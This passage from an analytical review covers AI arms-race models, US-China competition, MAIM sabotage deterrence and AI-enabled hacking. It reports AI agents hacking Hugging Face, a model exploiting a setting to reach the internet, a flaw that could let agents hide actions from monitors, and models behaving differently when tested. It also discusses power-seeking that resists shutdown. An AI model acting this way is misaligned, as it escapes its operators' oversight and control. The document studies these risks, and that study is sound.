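Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when teams know less about each other. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if enmity is 1 and each team's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.

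| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than the speed gained by neglecting safety. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

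An AI race can become more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. Two teams that discover they are nearly level both have a strong reason to neglect safety. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If enmity is low and ability matters little, however, knowing everyone's ability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

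Some models of AI races assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, and this changes the result. A small lead may then matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how "decisive" the race is. A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 98 per cent of the time if it is 20.

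Public knowledge of rivals' progress leads them to cut corners when they are close and relax when they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger unless the race is very decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. They give the example of the American atomic bomb project, which put speed ahead of safety partly because nobody knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

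Kreps hopes that a more open race would be more stable. Openness should help if luck matters a good deal or if the loser can catch up later, but it might make a close race worse if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could be decisive.

People in a laboratory behave somewhat like the follower in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' position in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development, while their general attitude to risk explained little of this choice. They became more careful when the risk to themselves was high. Volunteers playing for small stakes are very different from governments, but the result suggests that picking cautious people to run AI projects may not be enough to prevent unsafe development if they fall behind.

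### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would expose both to three dangers. The simplest is that either could lose, since at most one can win. American supporters of a race tend to write as if the United States would win. If winning did bring dominance, a country that started a race would have encouraged its rival to compete for the power to dominate it.

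The second danger is war. As earlier sections explain, leaders may have less time to think in a crisis, be unsure who is stronger, and fear a rival's sudden gain. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would increase tension over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The third risk is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot correct them. Developers train many models by rewarding them for doing what the trainer wants. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so developers learn little about why a model behaves as it does. Frontier models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A model with the wrong goals could therefore look safe until people depended on it.

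A very capable model might resist its operators and take things that people need even if it were not hostile, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. Rendall and colleagues think models already show milder versions of this behaviour. One of their examples is from July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

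Fearon is sceptical, partly because nobody can properly define a superintelligence that is beyond our understanding. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't establish how likely loss of control is, and the survey's respondents were guessing about machines that did not exist.

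A race would make loss of control more likely by leaving less time for safety research and drawing money and people away from it. It would also encourage secrecy, which would prevent outsiders from pointing out mistakes. American and Chinese researchers would find it harder to work together. The least careful developer might then decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 count found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build AGI, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns.

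Even a country too far ahead to be overtaken could still be harmed by its own AI, so Rendall and colleagues think both governments should want to avoid a race even if each cares only about its own citizens. The danger also gives them a reason to cooperate, because neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A country that found a reliable way to control advanced AI would have a similar reason to share it.

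### The case for racing

The best reason to race is the fear that a dangerous government would otherwise win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before rejecting it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters enormously who gains that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Someone who believes all this might expect an authoritarian winner to permanently end free elections around the world, and could reasonably accept a lot of risk to prevent that.

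Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the reasoning behind racing with a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. So both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced.

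Racing might help with safety. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use some of its lead to make AI safe. Safety researchers may also need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, slower AI progress would also slow safety research, and a delay would help less than it seems.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports Aschenbrenner. If enmity is 0.4, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.75. But racing could make the two countries more hostile. If enmity rises to 0.8 as the lead grows to 0.3, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.375. And if the other country speeds up in response, the lead may not grow at all.

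The leader would also have to use its lead to work on safety instead of getting further ahead. OpenAI's record is not encouraging. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team the following year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. Rendall and colleagues also worry that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

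The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma leave out any disaster that would harm both countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the added risk of disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1.5 if one of them races and by 3 if both do. Racing alone then gives 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the other country races, racing too gives −1 and holding back gives −1.5. A country should then race only if it expects its rival to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race, but they think that no such certainty exists and that each country can influence what the other does.

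### Whether the United States and China are racing

American officials often talk as if a race is under way. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Reuters, Bessent, his treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their technological lead. He added that a new understanding on human control of military AI had nothing to do with that competition.

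American policy has been less consistent. The government allowed Nvidia to sell China some powerful chips, then tightened its restrictions in November. This looks more like disagreement within the administration than a determined effort to win the race.

The evidence that China is racing is weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country is racing if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, so wanting a strong AI industry is not enough. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that neither China nor the United States has yet imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely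 constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That story gives American technology companies an argument against regulation.

If China's government had decided to race, it might well hide it. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk more about superintelligence. Chinese leaders may be holding back only because of the doubts about superintelligence that IAPS describes, and those doubts could fade.

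China publicly supports cooperation with the United States. In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to address the risks of AI together (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). This is some evidence of Chinese aims, but a country that is behind has a reason to favour cooperation with the leader, and Bessent said China was probably many years behind in chips.

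The United States and China are competing intensely, and the American government describes the competition as a race, but nobody has shown that China is racing for AGI in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense. That should matter a lot to American policy, since the best argument for racing depends on a rival who will race whatever the United States does. Rendall and colleagues fear that China will feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

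Friendlier relations could make a race safer even if neither country slowed down, because the country in the lead would have less reason to cut corners. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and are expected to meet again in Miami in December. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Because that assurance depends on both men staying in power, a developer planning several years ahead has to allow for their successors.

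### Whether racers can slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Several heads of rival companies soon supported him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Critics warned that government intervention could mostly protect the profits of the leading companies.

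A company gives up very little by supporting a slowdown until it slows down itself, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company can change how fast it develops AI at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company developing AI at full speed. Once the best AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

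Suppose two companies' profits grow by 5 per cent a year if both race, and by 2.5 per cent if both keep pace with safety. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster above about 2.5 per cent, both would earn more in the long run by keeping pace with safety. They may still race, because each could gain by moving ahead while the other held back. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race if the risk is low and can't settle into a permanent race if it is high. Between those levels, either racing or keeping pace with safety can last, and a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Public statements like those of September could change what companies do in this middle range if rivals believe them.

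Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide its best models for several months can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Pacing therefore depends partly on whether outsiders can check what is happening inside a company.

A company may be more willing to increase the risk of disaster when that risk is already high. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a case in which existing AI remains dangerous even if nobody develops it further. Suppose the next step would raise a company's profits by 5 per cent and the yearly risk of disaster by one percentage point, and the company discounts future profits by 5 per cent a year. If the existing risk is 5 per cent a year, the extra risk reduces the value of those profits by about 10 per cent, so the company stops. If the existing risk is 45 per cent, the extra risk reduces their value by only about 2 per cent, because the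 company already expects to lose most of its future profits, so it carries on. It would be better to agree on a slower pace before AI becomes that dangerous.

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its strongest models because a research model had exploited a faulty setting to get some access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

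This shows that a leading company will stop if its own systems cause an immediate problem, even though its rivals may carry on. But for a company six months ahead, 11 days is about 6 per cent of its lead. OpenAI paused to repair its defences, which it could do in less than two weeks, whereas waiting for safety research to catch up could take years, and nobody could be sure when it had. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this.

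A longer pause would probably require governments to hold back every serious competitor, and the American government has rejected doing so. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI with China. But in Shenzhen Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology and would not allow it. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he did accept that AI had some bad elements that needed careful handling. Xi was warmer and called for coordination on safety, but he did not offer to slow China's own development. The American government could still pay for research into tools for pacing AI development, as the scientists requested in their letter, while opposing any agreement that would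 use them.

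## Deterring a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage

A government that can't persuade a rival to slow its AI development could threaten to sabotage that development instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the United States and China can already threaten each other this way. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters states from bidding for AI dominance. If the threat works, no state makes such a bid, so its rivals have no reason to start a preventive war over it.

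### Why rivals would threaten sabotage, and how

Suppose the American government starts a programme to build superintelligence before anyone else. If the programme succeeds, the United States may be able to overpower China. If the Americans lose control of their AI, China is in danger too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that China would want to stop the programme whichever outcome it expected, and that the United States would want to stop a similar Chinese one.

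The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Its example is 10,000 copies of a model, each working about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade's worth of AI development would take a year.

A state that wanted to stop such a project would start by spying on the developer's messages, staff and buildings. It could then damage the project secretly, for example by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable, so the developer might blame an ordinary fault. Next, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that use missiles or bombs, although Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, it could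 attack many data centres at once or threaten things unrelated to AI.

The developer could try to protect its data centre by building it underground. But this might take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage, and a rival could strike before it was finished.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments should explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, so that a cyberattack on a data centre doesn't look like the start of a wider war. They should improve their cyberweapons to reduce the need for missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them tell a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one that runs a consumer chatbot. Governments should agree not to fortify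 their data centres, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences. The standoff is meant to buy time for a better arrangement rather than last for decades.

### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM invites comparison with mutual assured destruction. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM has none of them in the same way.

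| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Threats to sabotage AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI progress is gradual |
| Warning | Sensors can usually see missiles coming | States may hide projects or misjudge what an AI can do |
| Knowing who is responsible | Usually clear | AI could disguise who is behind an attack |
| Ability to respond after being attacked | Very likely to survive | Unknown |
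| Effect of the response | Almost certainly devastating | May fail or only cause a delay |
| Control of the technology | Weapons do nothing until someone launches them | AI may escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how deterrence works | Few governments have adopted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison was only a teaching aid. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to punish an attack, whereas MAIM works by threatening to stop a project before it succeeds. Under MAIM, a state therefore doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. It also doesn't matter much who carried out the sabotage, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it.

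This deals with two rows of the table but makes another more important. Nuclear retaliation can deter an attack even though it can't undo one, but sabotage is useful only if it can stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That isn't a reassuring precedent for peace, because the threat of attack wasn't enough and the United States eventually bombed Iran.

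### How reliable the sabotage would have to be

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose a bid for dominance is worth V if it succeeds, and sabotage would leave the bidder worse off by L than if it had never tried. Let q be the overall probability that sabotage stops the project, counting every method the rival might use. On average the bid is worth (1 − q)V − qL, so the threat deters it only if:

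q > V / (V + L)

If the prize, V, is worth 100 and L is 20, sabotage must have a more than 83 per cent chance of working to deter a bid. Three independent methods, each with an even chance of success, would be enough, since at least one would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. A government that believes more strongly in the dominance doctrine is harder to deter because it values the prize more. If it puts V at 1,000, the threshold rises to 98 per cent.

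In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack. This makes L small in the calculation. If L is only 5, sabotage has to work more than 95 per cent of the time, even with the smaller prize.

A rival could raise L by threatening harm beyond the loss of the project. If L were 400, a 20 per cent chance of successful sabotage would be enough. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that gives its writer's own view, describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment. The essay concludes that MAIM would probably need punishment to work, and that this would be much more dangerous.

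The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back. If it expects its rival to make a bid, holding back might be worth −10, and sabotage would then have to work more than 92 per cent of the time to deter it. If holding back is worth −20 or less, even certain sabotage won't deter the state, because a failed bid is no worse than holding back. So each state has to be confident that it could stop the other, which is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want both countries' data centres to remain vulnerable.

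### Hidden projects and unclear limits

Wildeford and Delaney worry that a state could hide a project underground or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, and that the buildings housing it are so large and hot that developers can't easily protect them from attack by putting them underground. They add that security at most AI companies is too weak to keep out a capable intelligence service.

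This is a good answer for now, but it may not last. In a comment on the IAPS review of the debate, a reader points out that if training becomes three times as efficient every year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years. The leading models would also have improved by then, so a small secret project might still be far behind. But if that amount of training was enough to start an intelligence recursion, the rival might find out too late.

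Even if a rival can see the building, it may not know when to act. According to MIRI's essay, a rival that waits until AI research is fully automated would have almost no time to respond, and a developer could approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack. If AI did 30 per cent of a company's research this year, 45 per cent next year and 60 per cent the year after, no single increase would look like a bid for dominance. Developers can also make a model much more capable after training, in ways they do not fully foresee.

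Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise limit. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no one has brought down the American power grid. If a developer goes too far, Hendrycks and Khoja say, some early sabotage can serve as a warning.

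Vague threats can deter a single deliberate act, such as bringing down a power grid, but a company that automates a little more research each month could pass a rival's limit without knowing it. Secret sabotage would then be a poor warning, because the developer may mistake it for an ordinary fault. A state could announce that it was responsible, but it would then lose much of the benefit of secrecy. Unclear limits therefore remain a problem for this kind of deterrence, though they would be a smaller one if governments talked regularly about which projects alarmed them.

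Inspections could make the limits clearer, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI's essay objects that this is circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to depend on spying at first and on agreed inspections later. That is possible, but the threat would be least reliable at the start, when states had only spies to inform them.

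### Sabotage that only causes a delay

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore the last good copy after an attack. Destroying equipment may not achieve much more. MIRI's essay estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Its writer also took part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but the writer never saw it stop AI development altogether. Few such exercises have taken place, and players may be more persistent than a government that has just lost a real data centre.

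The threat of a delay may not deter a state. Suppose the state would lose 20 from sabotage, but its delayed project would still be worth 60. It would gain 40 even if sabotage were certain, so it would make the bid. The threat can deter the state only if the delay would greatly reduce the project's value, for instance by giving the rival time to catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on, but think MAIM would still be useful. The state would have to spend time and money protecting its project, and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, other countries would learn that its intentions were hostile.

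This is a reasonable case for slowing AI down, but it is much weaker than the original claim. No attack takes place if the threat deters a project, but if sabotage only delays it, the rival has to keep attacking, and each attack could spread the conflict.

### Whether sabotage would lead to war

The other side could also threaten to retaliate for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 American review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. A missile strike would be even riskier. According to the IAPS review, it appears that if China struck the United States with long-range missiles, Americans couldn't be sure the strike wasn't nuclear.

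Suppose China values being dominated at −100 and nuclear war at −1,000, and is sure that an American project will lead to domination unless it is stopped. Sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of stopping it but carries a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. China then expects to gain 60 and lose 50, so sabotage is barely worthwhile. If the risk of war is 10 per cent, China should hold back. It should also hold back at 5 per cent if it thinks the project has only an even chance of leading to domination, because the expected gain falls to 30. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a state could fear a rival's project and still not sabotage it.

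Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this describes a bid for dominance better than an attempt to stop one. They also argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country such as Russia, which can't compete in AI, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

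Defenders of MAIM are right that rejecting it would not make the race safe, but that doesn't show that MAIM would make it safer. Their case depends on both governments recognising how far they have escalated and going no further. In a crisis, a government whose power stations have just failed may not know whether the attacker wanted to stop a training run or prepare for war. This seems the most serious remaining objection for the question of peace.

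Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument in the IAPS review. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. The figures are personal guesses, and a reader who commented on the review arrived at about 60 per cent for milder forms of sabotage. Delaney and the reader both think cyberattacks are much more likely than missile strikes.

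### What happened to data centres in the war with Iran

The war that began in 2026 between Iran and the United States and Israel provides some evidence about physical attacks. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that these buildings are hard to hide and their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders, not missiles.

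Amazon divides each region into at least three separate zones, so one can take over if another fails. The disruption was local and limited at first, but in April a second Bahraini zone failed, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent.

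These attacks support the claim that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair. They also show how backups limit the harm. An AI developer could keep copies of its model in several countries, but it would still need somewhere to run them. A project that depends on one enormous site is therefore more exposed than an ordinary cloud service that can move its customers to other sites.

We can learn much less about retaliation from the attacks. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain facility because Amazon supported the American military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July they also claimed to have hit that hub with cruise missiles. Iran's reason was American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, according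 to Williams (2026) in *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*. If the July strike happened as Iran claimed, it hit a region that had been offline since April.

Iran and the United States were already at war, so these strikes don't show how a government would respond to such a strike in peacetime. Iran was also retaliating for military attacks and did not claim to be stopping a bid for superintelligence. But its conduct suggests that a state at war may treat a foreign company's data centres as ordinary targets, even in countries that merely host its enemy's bases.

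The UAE's reaction is a problem for MAIM. In September it was considering changes to a planned five-gigawatt AI campus whose partners include OpenAI and Nvidia. The options included spreading the buildings across the country, putting some underground, and protecting them with blast-resistant concrete and interceptors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to leave such sites exposed, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification as a sign of hostile intentions. But a country has good reason to fortify its data centres just after drones have hit them, even if it has no interest in dominating anyone.

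Some of MAIM's critics at RAND would encourage this kind of protection. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. A rival has less to gain from attacking an industry that can absorb the damage. But the same protection would make it harder to stop a real bid for dominance, so governments can't fully pursue both resilience and deterrence through the threat of sabotage.

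### Sharing the power to shut AI down

States could avoid some of these dangers by agreeing beforehand on a way to stop each other's projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang briefly suggest "joint off-switches". In a more ambitious version, several countries would pool their AI chips under an international organisation and share the power to shut them down. Members could then stop a dangerous project without missiles or secret attacks, and each would have accepted the possibility of a shutdown when it joined.

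The members would have to decide how many of them must agree to a shutdown. Suppose there are five, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance every year of wanting a shutdown by mistake or for selfish reasons. If any member can act alone, the chance of an unjustified shutdown each year is about 23 per cent. If two have to agree, it falls to about 2 per cent.

Requiring two members to use their switches would make the system only slightly less reliable in an emergency. Suppose one member tries to seize the pool, and each of the other four has a switch that works 90 per cent of the time. If all four try their switches, the chance that at least two work is 99.6 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in the earlier example. This again assumes that the switches fail independently, so they should not all run the same software.

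A country that hosted the chips might also disconnect the switches by force. The members could limit this danger by spreading the pool evenly across five countries, so that no host could seize more than a fifth of it. They might still hesitate to use the switches if their banks and hospitals depended on the same chips.

The country with the most chips would give up the most by joining, and the United States currently rejects much weaker limits on AI. Every member would also have to believe that nobody was keeping many chips outside the pool. Even then, the switches could not stop a stolen model from running elsewhere.

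## Attack and defence as capability spreads

A stolen or published model can run on anyone's chips. Criminals, terrorists and small states might then do things that only a few governments could do before, but so might the people who defend against them. Which side gains more depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma gets worse when attacking is easier, because states then have more to fear from each other and more reason to strike first.

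### How growing investment can favour attack, then defence

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. Scholars have usually treated that balance as a fixed feature of an era's weapons. One of their main examples is the search for unknown flaws in software, which an attacker can use only if the defender hasn't found them.

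Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find a share x of them, independently. The attacker finds 100x, and the defender has missed a share 1 − x of those, so the number the attacker can use is on average:

100·x·(1 − x)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equally good tools. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses. On average, there are 9 of these if each side finds a tenth of the flaws, 25 if each finds half, 9 if each finds nine tenths, and about 1 if each finds 99 per cent. Better tools help the attacker at first because, while both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones. Once the defender finds nearly all the flaws, the attacker has few left to use.

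On the same figures, if the defender has found 50 flaws, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one that works, a twenty-fifth of the defender's effort. If the defender has found 90, the attacker needs about a ninth of the effort, and if the defender has found 99, the attacker needs about as much effort as the defender. A small criminal group is therefore most dangerous in the middle of this progression.

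Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps along a border where an attacker can mass its troops, but a large enough army leaves none. Missile attacks on a ship probably follow a different pattern. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and stops 90 per cent of the missiles, one gets through from a salvo of ten and 100 from a salvo of 1,000. Interceptors would get in each other's way long before they formed a solid wall. Drones can hover and take on several attackers in turn, so very large swarms might eventually favour the defender, though Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain.

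*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are worse off when attackers have a moderate advantage than when they have a very large one. With a moderate advantage, states have to pay for big armies to deter attacks, and the wars that still happen are big. War is likely when the advantage is very large, but it tends to be short and small.

### Slow repairs and unequal tools

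The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but somebody still has to write a repair, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. If, before an attack, defenders repair only a share f of the flaws they find, the attacker can use 100·x·(1 − f·x) flaws, where x is the share each side finds. With f at 0.5, that is 37.5 flaws when each side finds half, and about 50 when each finds 99 per cent. The number peaks at x = 1/(2f), so if f is 0.5 or less, the number of flaws the attacker can use keeps rising as both sides' tools improve.

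It also matters which side has the better tools. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. If the attacker finds 90 and the defender finds and fixes 50, the attacker can use 45 on average. If the attacker finds 50 and the defender finds and fixes 90, the attacker can use only five on average.

Some of the model's other assumptions may favour one side too much. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that different automated tools may find the same flaws, which would help defenders if they repair them quickly. But programmers keep writing code with new flaws. An attacker may also need only one flaw. When each side finds 99 per cent of flaws, the attacker has one usable flaw on average and a 63 per cent chance of having at least one.

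*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the idea to organisations that lag behind in security. It points out that there are already more flaws than attackers can exploit. A small hospital with old software may be safe mostly because nobody has bothered to attack it, and cheap AI labour could end that protection even if it finds no new flaws.

Something like this seems to be happening already. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reports that a Chinese engineer released a tool called Artex in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, and that hackers adapted it for attacks. It typically tries known flaws that the target hasn't fixed. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed Artex control panels by early November. In some attacks, the intruders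 gained privileged access in less than three hours, so an organisation that takes a week to install fixes couldn't keep up.

### What AI can do to a computer network

The best public measurements of AI's hacking ability come from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures time horizons for hacking, as METR does for software, but at a success rate of 80 per cent rather than 50 per cent. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than that trend implied. The estimate is rough, since only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

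AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. One, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. By May, a version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network, and it was built with a route for the attacker.

A much harder test followed in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network called Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for attackers. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research section in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical successful run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168.

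AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards turned off and no human defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than it intended. The security company Irregular had found, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the AISI test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

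### How long defenders have before everyone has the same tools

OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on their own computers, so they can watch for misuse and ban users. Some other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run privately. Users can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

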